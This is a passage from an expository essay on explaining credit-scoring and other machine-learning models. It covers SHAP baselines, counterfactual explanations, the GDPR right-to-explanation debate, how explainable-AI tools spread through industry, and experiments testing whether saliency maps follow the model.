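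For a scorecard, SHAP matches one of the two methods in the official commentary on Regulation B. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the formula for a linear model: an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. In the earlier example with income and payment history, these shares are the applicant's shortfalls against all applicants. An analyst who averaged only applicants near the cut-off would get the other set of shortfalls, so the choice of baseline is open in SHAP, as it is in the commentary.

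SHAP extends this kind of accounting to models that have no points table. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) applies Shapley values to a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that predicts credit default. The forest's prediction for one case was 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53. The input "Current Actual UPB" accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 difference.

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because k inputs form 2ᵏ possible sets. Thirty inputs already form more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of sets. It uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but replaces the weights that LIME's user chooses with a fixed formula:

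$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Here |z′| is the number of inputs present. With these weights and no penalty for complexity, the regression returns Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. In one study, they told people that a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise, then asked them to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In this and a similar study about sharing prize money, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. The participants knew exactly how each score worked, so they were not just judging whether an explanation sounded reasonable. But the studies tested how people think credit should be divided in very small models, not whether they can understand a complex model from its SHAP values.

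### What it means to leave out an input

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so when only some inputs are known, SHAP calculates the expected output by filling in the rest with values from other applicants and averaging the results. The conditional version of SHAP, also called observational, takes those values only from applicants who match the known inputs, while the interventional version takes them from all applicants.

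Both versions give the same answer when the inputs are independent, as in the example of the job and the payment record, but they differ when inputs are related. Suppose input 1 records whether an applicant has a bank account and input 2 whether she has a debit card. Half of all applicants have both and half have neither. The model approves everyone with an account and does not use the card. An applicant with neither gets an output of 0, compared with an average of 1/2.

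| What the computer knows | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No account | 0 | 0 |
| No card | 0 | 1/2 |
| No account and no card | 0 | 0 |

In the conditional version, knowing that she has no card is enough to predict a refusal, because nobody without a card has an account. Whichever fact comes first is therefore assigned the whole fall of 1/2, and averaging over the two orders gives each fact −1/4. In the interventional version, the missing card never changes the expected output, so the account gets −1/2 and the card gets 0.

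An adverse action notice based on the conditional version would present the missing card as a reason equal in importance to the missing account. The notice would break Regulation B's accuracy rule because the model never used the card.

The example follows one in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019). They argue that an explanation should treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output and show what happens when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone, as the interventional version does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation, assuming for simplicity that inputs were independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was the right method and that attempts to make it more like the conditional version were mistaken.

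Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a model trained on real diabetes data. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional version gave them non-zero shares. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could conclude that it uses a characteristic it does not use.

The interventional version also has a weakness, because it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as an applicant with an account but no card. This doesn't matter if the model ignores cards, but a complex model that uses both inputs could return almost anything for such an applicant, since it had no similar cases to learn from. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this concern about Shapley methods in 2017. The conditional version also has a use for regulators, who might want to know which facts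 about people predict the outcome, including facts that the model never receives directly. For a notice of reasons, though, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the creditor must tell the applicant which factors it used. Günther and colleagues report that practitioners mainly use the interventional version, partly because it is much easier to estimate.

Sundararajan and Najmi think the many possible versions make the uniqueness result meaningless. The theorem identifies one formula, but the formula's results depend on how the analyst represents a missing input. They favour filling in missing inputs from a single reference case, which again requires someone to choose a baseline.

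Two well-founded methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and the analyst compares the values 1 and 3 with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input values. The Shapley formula attributes 1/2 to each input, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised this example, considered the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

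### Why the methods appealed

The introductions to these papers give practical reasons for explaining a model, such as deciding whether to trust it, finding its faults and helping doctors interpret its predictions. They do not mention legal duties to explain decisions. This supports the view that engineers developed the methods to meet their own needs.

LIME and Kernel SHAP work on any model that a computer can run repeatedly. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this as a way to compare models and to explain future ones. Integrated gradients is less general, since it does not work on sets of decision trees, but it needs only an operation that deep learning software already provides. The methods were usually fast enough on small inputs. On a laptop, LIME explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, but explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

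Post-hoc methods also let an organisation add an explanation without changing the model or its accuracy. Lundberg and Lee described a growing tension between accuracy and interpretability, because the most accurate models for large data sets were often too complex for even experts to interpret. Post-hoc methods seemed to remove the need to choose between the two.

The output was short and easy to read. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that nobody could make sense of hundreds or thousands of weights, and they limited explanations to six words in their experiment with crowd workers. SHAP gives every input a number, but a user can sort the numbers and keep the largest. An American creditor could copy the names of a refused applicant's four most negative inputs into her adverse action notice.

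## The dispute over a right to explanation in the GDPR, 2016 to 2018

The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. In between, lawyers and computer scientists argued about whether it would require organisations to explain individual automated decisions. American law was already clear that creditors had to give refused applicants specific reasons, whatever software they used to find them.

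### Forerunners in France and in the 1995 Directive

France's data protection act of January 1978 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when an organisation used the results against them. It also barred public agencies and companies from judging a person's conduct solely by an automated profile.

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to write similar rules into national law. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The article allowed exceptions, and the only safeguard it named for these was a chance for people to give their point of view. Article 12(a) gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in the automated processing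 of their data, at least for such decisions.

Member states never agreed on how much people could know about the logic behind automated decisions. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) found that courts had hardly tested the question in more than twenty years. French and British law required organisations to disclose the factors they considered, but not the exact weight of each. German law went further and let people ask for the main reasons for a decision against them.

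In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a request for details of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The court held that a person may learn which data went into her score, but not the formula, the weights or the groups the bureau compared her with. It also found no automated decision, because a person had made the final decision and the score had only helped to prepare it. In an Austrian case, the data protection commission found no automated decision about the individual because the company had relied on data about her peer group. Almost any credit score would fall outside the rules on that reasoning, since a score predicts one person's behaviour from the records of others.

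Enforcement of the Directive was also weak. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) write in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that few companies complied because the fines were so small. The GDPR raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and it applies in every member state without national legislation.

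### The text of the GDPR

Five provisions and one recital matter to the dispute. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble that explains the purpose of a law.

| Provision | What the person receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Notice that automated decision-making exists, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences | When the organisation collects her data, or within a month if the data come from someone else |
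| Article 15(1)(h) | The same information | Whenever she asks |
| Article 22(1) | A right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects | Unless an exception applies |
| Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to express her view, and a chance to contest the decision | When an exception for contracts or consent applies |
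| Recital 71 | The same safeguards, and "an explanation of the decision reached" | After the decision |

Article 22(1) does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards.

Only the recital mentions an explanation of the decision. The Court of Justice had held in 1989 that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. Lawmakers also appear to have put the explanation there deliberately. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed a binding right to an explanation of the decision. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states, suggested putting the explanation in a recital instead, and the final text did so.

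### The arguments for and against a right

Goodman and Flaxman wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), two months after the GDPR's adoption, that the regulation would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They based this on Article 22, which requires safeguards for people subject to automated decisions without listing them all, and on Articles 13 and 14, which require organisations to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. They reasoned that an organisation can provide this information only if a human can understand the trained model.

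They proposed that such explanations should, at a minimum, let people see which inputs matter most to a model's predictions and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. These questions are about the whole model, so CK might not learn from the answers why she herself was refused.

Goodman and Flaxman thought the GDPR could require a complete overhaul of widely used techniques, and they urged computer scientists to take the lead in designing algorithms that people could understand. They saw little hope of explaining the weights in a deep network, but thought it promising to measure each input's influence by querying the finished model, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do. The papers that introduced those two methods did not mention legal duties, so Goodman and Flaxman's paper is better evidence than either that researchers expected the law to create demand for such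 tools.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that no such right existed. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one decision. A general explanation could include the types of data the system uses and the structure of its decision tree, while an explanation of one decision could include the weight of each factor in a particular person's case. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards. Before an organisation has made a decision, it can only explain how the system works in general.

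They then examined each possible legal basis. Recital 71 lists almost the same safeguards as Article 22(3) but also includes an explanation of the decision, and the drafting history convinced them that legislators had deliberately left this out of the article. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, so they can require only a general description of the system. Article 15 was harder to rule out because a person can use it after a decision. But its wording matches that of Articles 13 and 14, and the phrase "envisaged consequences" suggests future effects. They also expected courts to follow national practice under the Directive, which had mostly limited people to general information. They concluded that the GDPR contained a "right to be informed" but no right to an explanation of specific decisions.

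This argument is strong on the recital and on advance notice, but weaker on Article 15, where the same words could reasonably require more detail because there is now a decision to ask about. The distinction between the system and the decision also depends on the model. If the invented lender publishes its points table, an applicant who has moved twice and applies at 2 a.m. can work out in advance that she will score 60 and be refused. A general description of the system then contains the reasons for her refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi accepted this for simple models that an organisation discloses in full. With a complex model, a general description does not explain the individual decision, so their reading gives the least help to the applicants who need it most.

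They also argued that even a proper right to explanation would cover few decisions. Parliament had wanted to include decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text says "solely". On a strict reading, an organisation could avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave had rejected a similar reading of the earlier Directive, arguing that a decision is still automated if the person who formally makes it does not actively assess the software's result. Trade secrets could narrow the right further, although recital 63 rules out using them to refuse all information.

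Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi recommended legislation to improve transparency and did not oppose a right to explanation. They thought courts might create such a right, either by deciding that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it or by reading Article 15 more broadly. They considered the broader reading plausible but unlikely. The Court of Justice adopted it in CK's case in 2025.

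Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no single provision bears the name "right to explanation" but denied that the right was "illusory". They based it on Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, so their argument does not depend on the recital. They argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic involved is a right to explanation. The scope of that right depends on what counts as "meaningful". A list of data types may satisfy someone who wants to know roughly how lenders work, but a person who wants to contest a loan refusal needs to know what counted against her.

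In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to explanation was probably the wrong remedy, because people could receive explanations and still be unable to do anything about the decisions. They placed more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as certification schemes and the duty to assess a system's risks in advance, which make the organisation examine its system before anyone complains. The title of their 2018 follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, raises the possibility of a "right to better decisions" instead. Their objection holds even if Selbst and Powles are right about the text, since American applicants had a clear right to reasons and Sara Higgins still had to guess that her savings account was the problem.

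### The authorities' guidelines of 2018

In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, through which the EU's national data protection authorities then cooperated, published guidelines on automated decisions that mostly supported the narrower reading. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in their paper on counterfactual explanations, quote its advice that organisations should find "simple ways" to tell people about the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily explaining or disclosing the algorithm. An organisation could describe the categories of data it uses, why they are relevant, and how it builds a profile from them. Under Article 15, the Working Party expected organisations to describe the possible consequences of the processing, not the reasons for a single decision.

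The guidelines also called for information that would help a person challenge the decision, such as the factors considered and their weight "on an aggregate level". Aggregate weights conflict with that purpose, because an average may have little to do with why a particular person was refused.

According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), the Working Party suggested a more demanding approach for experts, in which organisations audit their algorithms to prove that they work as intended and do not produce discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results. Such an audit tests the system itself, so it does not depend on whether an explanation sounds reasonable to an applicant.

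A company could meet the Working Party's expectations about what to tell individuals with a few general paragraphs in its privacy notice, without using LIME or SHAP. If the GDPR increased demand for such tools in these years, it was more likely because people expected courts to require more, or because many believed the law already did.

### Counterfactual explanations

The legal argument did not resolve how to explain a complex model's decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had described an explanation of a single decision as information that an organisation might hold, such as the weights of the factors, though they noted that complex methods could limit what it could provide. A complex model may have no such weights to disclose, and attribution methods can produce conflicting estimates in their place.

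Later in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell questioned whether anyone could turn a network with more than ten million parameters into information that a layperson would understand. They were also sceptical of simple local models such as LIME's, which can give widely varying estimates of an input's importance even when there is only one input. Nobody had studied how to make the limits of these models clear to the public. They warned that a law requiring organisations to convey a model's internal logic could rule out many standard methods.

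They proposed instead to report how a decision depends on facts about the person, without explaining the system's internal logic. They wanted organisations to give these counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where a human had the final say. This would have gone well beyond what the GDPR requires.

When a computer trains a model, it keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data about one person:

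$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is an altered version of her, f_w is the model with its weights w, and y′ is the result she wants. The first term penalises an altered applicant who does not get that result. The second term, d, measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The computer solves the problem repeatedly with larger values of λ, which increases the penalty for missing the desired result, until the model's output is close enough to y′. Ideally, this finds the smallest change that would get the applicant the result she wants.

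The distance has to make different inputs comparable, since a change of one pound in income is trivial and a change of one year in a job is not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest this formula:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values for input k and the median value. If that gap is £10,000 for income and one year for time in a job, a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5 and two more years count as 2. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

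The researchers tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They searched for changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. With an unweighted squared distance, the search gave race meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data contained only 0 and 1. The researchers then ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. These searches raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowered another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With the distance given above, the earlier grades stayed the same, and the search changed only the exam score and, for the black students, race. One black student with an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction if she had scored 33.5 and been white.

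This method can answer the question that SHAP left open for the applicant who has neither a steady job nor a clean payment record. SHAP gives the two facts equal shares whether the lender requires both or accepts either one. Suppose that approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, that each change adds 1 to the distance, and that λ is 10. The formula then gives these totals:

| Change | Lender requires both | Lender accepts either |
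|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Steady job only | 11 | 1 |
| Clean payment record only | 11 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If the lender requires both, the lowest total is 2, and she learns from the explanation that she would have got the loan with a steady job and a clean record. If the lender accepts either, the lowest total is 1, and she learns that one of the two would have been enough.

Anyone with access to the model can check this explanation by running the altered application through it. If the model approves the loan, the explanation is true of the model. Unlike a test of SHAP values, this test of faithfulness doesn't depend on choosing a baseline, and a counterfactual can pass it. But the counterfactual's claim is very limited, and most objections concern what it leaves out.

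Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. In the second case above, a steady job and a clean record are equally close counterfactuals, and the lender could choose to mention only one. The search for counterfactuals can also produce different answers depending on where it starts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen partly for their relevance and for whether the person can change the facts involved. They leave the method of choosing for later work. Unless a law or regulator sets the method, the organisation decides which counterfactuals to give, much as an American creditor chooses the baseline that determines its main reasons.

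Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make. The black student in the experiment could not change her race. Because the method treats inputs as independent, it can also suggest changes that are possible separately but not together. An applicant might reach the required income only by changing jobs, which would reset her time in the job to zero and could lead to another refusal. The researchers reply that independence is a sensible assumption when a person is checking her data for mistakes, since an error in one entry need not affect the others. They add that an accurate model of how the inputs affect each other would be very hard to build and explain. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as a way to look for errors, but a weaker defence of them as advice on what to do next.

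The search can also find a change that alters the decision only because the model behaves strangely. Image classifiers can give a different label after alterations that people can barely see, and the same kind of search finds those alterations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell concede that the altered case must be realistic as well as close to the original, and that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for images.

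A true counterfactual can also leave out most of the rule. The invented lender could tell its refused applicant that it would have accepted her at noon, without mentioning the two moves that lost her three times as many points as the hour did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. They consider this an advantage, because people can use the explanation without understanding the model and companies can give it with less risk to their trade secrets. They recommend statistical analysis of many decisions to find systematic bias, which individual counterfactuals may not reveal. In their own experiment, the network used race in its predictions, but the white students' counterfactuals mentioned only their exam scores.

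## How explainable AI became an industry, 2016 to 2021

In August 2016, four months after the EU adopted the GDPR, the American military's research agency, DARPA, offered to fund research on explaining complex models. Over the next five years, explanation grew from a small research topic into a product that software companies sold and a British regulator recommended. The dispute over the GDPR continued throughout those years, so the law is an obvious possible cause of this growth, but not the only one.

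### DARPA's programme

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for systems that users could understand, "appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Its examples include an intelligence analyst whose software recommends an item for investigation and an operator deciding how to use an autonomous system on future missions. These users choose whether to rely on a machine, but CK, the Austrian customer, had no such choice because the phone company had already relied on her score.

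DARPA suggested three approaches. Researchers could redesign deep networks to make them easier to explain, train models that were readable from the start, or experiment on a finished model and infer a simpler one from its behaviour. DARPA cited LIME, published that year, as an example of the last approach. It also suggested that researchers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This was one idea in a long document, but it shows that a funder could ask for plausible explanations for reasons unrelated to any legal duty to explain.

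Work on DARPA's explainable AI programme began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). DARPA put the programme's budget at $11.1 million for fiscal year 2017. A year later, it put the budget at $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and requested $26.1 million for 2020. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at nearly $8 million.

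The planned experiments would compare people who did a task with full explanations, partial explanations or none. Researchers would record users' satisfaction, how well they did the task, and whether they could predict what the system would do next. Satisfaction mostly measures how plausible the explanations seem to users. Prediction is a harder test, because a plausible but inaccurate explanation should lead users to wrong predictions.

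About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. DARPA had planned a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, but the psychology team produced only descriptive models. Some of the research suggested that training a system to produce explanations could improve its performance, although DARPA had assumed that more explainable models would usually be less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate that assumption with a graph they call "notional". The programme ended in 2021 without finding a method that suited every kind of user. Its software remains available in a public toolkit, XAITK.

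### The growth in research

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. Most were in computer science, and the number grew from year to year. In other fields, such as medicine, growth was strongest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. A smaller collection, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), has only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, but the number rises steadily from 2016, with a marked jump in 2018.

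Part of this growth may reflect a change in vocabulary. Jacovi found many of the papers by searching for terms such as "explainable AI", and notes that these terms are much newer than the research they describe. Such a search is more likely to miss work on the same problem that used other terms.

The timing of the 2018 jump in explainable AI research does not by itself show that the GDPR caused it. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, found that research shifted towards explainable AI around 2018 and pointed out that the GDPR took effect that year. But a paper published in 2018 usually reports work that began earlier. The GDPR's adoption in 2016 could have prompted that work, but so could LIME, SHAP or DARPA's funding, all of which had arrived by the end of 2017.

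Researchers' statements about the law are more informative. The 2021 survey equates Article 22 of the GDPR with a right to explainability, and the 2020 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also says that the article introduced a right to an explanation. Article 22 does not mention explanations, so some computer scientists evidently believed that the law required more than its text clearly did, and even a mistaken belief about the law can create demand.

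Computer scientists do not seem to have read widely in law. *Accountable Algorithms* received 44% of the citations to legal papers in the computer science papers that Jacovi studied. Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the right to explanation also reached a technical audience, but the database that Jacovi used classifies it as mathematics. It was the third most cited paper in that category, with only 1% of the citations. Within their own field, computer scientists cited the papers on LIME and SHAP most.

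A reference to the GDPR in a paper's introduction is also weak evidence of motive. The researcher may have chosen the problem because of the law, or may have cited it to show that work already under way had a practical use.

### Software and official advice

The large technology companies soon packaged the methods for their customers. In 2019, IBM released AI Explainability 360, Microsoft released InterpretML, and Google added explanations to its cloud service. Amazon released SageMaker Clarify in 2020. Engineers could now use a method without having to implement it from a research paper.

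*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey written with help from staff at the British bank NatWest, observes that data scientists often do not know the academic explanation methods or struggle to tell them apart, and so end up using "industry standards such as SHAP". SHAP was then three years old. On this account, many users adopted it because other people did, without comparing it with the alternatives.

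Start-ups sold explanations too. By 2019 Ankur Taly, who co-invented integrated gradients, had joined Fiddler Labs, a company that sells software for explaining and monitoring models. Vendors also had an incentive to simplify. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an organisation that developed counterfactual explanations for healthcare. The organisation found that its clients would ideally want an explainability score, along with measures of fairness and robustness, and devised such a score. Clients can use it to compare two models, but a refused applicant cannot learn from it why they were refused.

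Official advice came later. In the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry, the British government had promised guidance on explaining AI decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI. SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) reported its publication in May 2020, after a consultation in late 2019.

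The guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (2020) tells organisations how to explain decisions to the people they affect. Its second part, *Explaining AI in practice*, covers "supplementary tools" for extracting elements of a black-box model's workings, and the guidance includes an annexe on supplementary models. These tools and models are post-hoc explanation methods. A British company that wanted to keep a complex model could now cite its regulator's advice on how to add an explanation to it.

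The ICO's guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, is not a statutory code, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law for that reason alone. It also arrived too late to explain the growth before 2020. According to the ICO's page for the guidance, it has been under review since Parliament changed the underlying law through the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025.

While preparing the guidance, the ICO and the Turing Institute spoke with industry representatives. ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* quotes their finding that participants "generally felt confident they could technically explain" AI decisions. The participants worried more about cost, commercial secrets and people gaming the system. Their confidence was self-reported, and nobody had tested whether their explanations were faithful. Companies that had tried to use the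 methods were less confident.

### Who used the explanations

To learn how organisations used explanations, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs led the first set of interviews, with around twenty data scientists at technology and financial companies that did not yet use explanation tools. The second set was with about thirty people from some twenty organisations, half of them companies and half universities or other non-profits. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field.

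The data scientists in the first group mainly wanted help with their own work. They struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether new data had begun to differ from the training data. They also said that organisations whose models affected people directly wanted explanations partly to comply with current or expected regulation. One company wanted to "show your work" when it gave customers reasons for underwriting decisions.

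Financial companies had a further legal reason to want explanations. Their internal risk and legal teams had to review every model before use, applying tests from guidance such as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 to make banks manage the risks of their models. One test was whether a model was conceptually sound, and the data scientists saw explanations as a way to check this. This demand did not come from a right to explanation. The explanations were for colleagues, who could ask for the model and run more tests on it.

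In the second group, the most common explanations were feature attributions, usually based on Shapley values. Engineers used them most, to check and debug their models. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in one each. None of the eight lists the person affected by the decision as the recipient. None of the interviewees had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole, although that is mostly what a regulator needs.

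Organisations gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and returned the same few unusual drivers for everybody. Others feared that explanations would reveal private data. Many found that the explanations conflicted with what their experts believed, and some had an expert check each one before a user could see it.

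Using experts in this way means judging explanations by how plausible they seem. One organisation, which helped lenders explain credit models, had risk analysts review Shapley values to check that a model relied on the same facts as a person would. It found that LIME gave counterintuitive results. Bhatt and colleagues attribute such results to LIME's random sampling, which can change the explanation of a single case from one run to the next. This instability is a good reason to distrust LIME, but a strange explanation can also be correct when the model itself is strange, as with the invented lender's rule about applications at night. An analyst who trusts only sensible-looking explanations will miss such a rule.

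These analysts had access to the models and good reason to want the truth about them, but they still judged explanations partly by whether they looked right. This complicates the claim that legal duties led organisations to accept unfaithful tools.

The study's sample was small, and members of the Partnership on AI were probably more interested in explanation than most companies. Several authors worked for firms with a stake in the subject, including Fiddler Labs and IBM. These biases would tend to exaggerate the use of explanations, so they do not easily account for the finding that so few explanations reached the people affected. But the study cannot show how common any practice was across the industry, or what happened after 2019.

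### How much of the growth came from law

This research began for reasons other than law. Saliency maps appeared three years before the GDPR, LIME was developed for practical purposes, and DARPA had military users in mind. Engineers would have wanted to debug their models even without the GDPR.

Bhatt and colleagues found that affected people rarely received the explanations, which suggests that duties to them were not the main cause of the growth. Law could still have driven it if companies were preparing for rules they expected, or if they bought tools to reassure regulators and never meant to show anyone the results. There is a little support for this in the interviews. One research scientist said that "higher-ups" had marketed explainability inside the organisation, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a checkbox. But those executives wanted to satisfy their organisations'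 own AI principles, which are not law.

The case that law helped the field grow is strongest in finance, where supervisors expected banks to examine their models and American creditors already had to give applicants reasons for their decisions. Elsewhere, law probably helped by giving researchers a reason to call their work urgent and vendors a selling point. It was therefore a contributing cause, though probably a minor one before 2018. This evidence is not enough to estimate what share of the growth it caused.

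Researchers could look for better evidence of whether the law increased demand for explanation software. Jacovi's collection includes abstracts, so a researcher could count how many mention the GDPR or credit law each year and check whether the share rose before or after 2018. Sales contracts would be more useful, because they might record whether a customer bought a tool for debugging, internal audit or notices to applicants. The most direct test would compare similar companies that were and weren't subject to these laws. If both groups adopted explanation software at the same rate, the law made little difference to demand.

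## Experiments on whether explanations follow the model, 2017 to 2022

While companies were adopting explanation software, researchers began to test whether its output depends on the model at all. Most changed the model or its input in a way that should have had a known effect on the explanation, then checked for that effect.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys everything it has learned, so a map that reflects the network's computation should look completely different afterward.

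The researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that labels photographs, in 17 stages, starting with the layers closest to the output. After each stage, they drew new saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

In another test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network labelled new pictures no better than chance. If a map shows how a network tells one digit from another, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

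Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised every layer of the network.

Guided backpropagation had seemed an improvement because its maps are cleaner than raw gradient maps. Adebayo and colleagues compare its maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using a trained model. In a photograph of a dog, many of the sharpest outlines belong to the dog, so a tracing of them looks like a sensible explanation for the label "dog".

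Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation, the researchers could still make out a bird in the map of one photograph, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value was still similar. But the signs had changed, and when the researchers took them into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

The digit stays visible after the weights are randomised because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, the black background around a white digit gets 0 whatever the weights are, so only the digit can show up on the map. Someone who checks the map by looking for the digit will therefore be satisfied. A creditor looking for reasons for a refusal would need the signs of the values, which did change when the weights were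 randomised.

A map can pass these tests and still be wrong, because it could change with the weights yet misrepresent their effect. Adebayo and colleagues offer the tests as a first check rather than as a verdict on existing methods.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both fall on that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it marked the correct object and its map clearly differed from the random network's. This refutes the idea that guided backpropagation always ignores the model, but someone with an ordinary photograph of one object still could not tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

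### Recoding the data

Recording the same facts differently should not change an explanation. Suppose a lender's model awards two points for each year in a job, so an applicant with three years gets 6 points. A simple attribution method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. The lender then starts recording how many years each applicant is above or below ten, so her entry becomes −7, and adds 20 points to everyone's total to compensate. She still gets 2 × (−7) + 20 = 6 points, but the attribution is now 2 × (−7) = −14, so the same three years appear to count against her.

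Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this experiment on networks that recognise handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same pictures with values from −1 to 0. The researchers adjusted a constant in each first-layer unit to cancel the shift:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m$$

Here m is the shift, w is the unit's list of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are its constants before and after the shift. In the lender's case, w is 2 and m is −10, which gives the extra 20 points. The two networks had the same weights, gave the same output for every picture, and were both 98.3% accurate.

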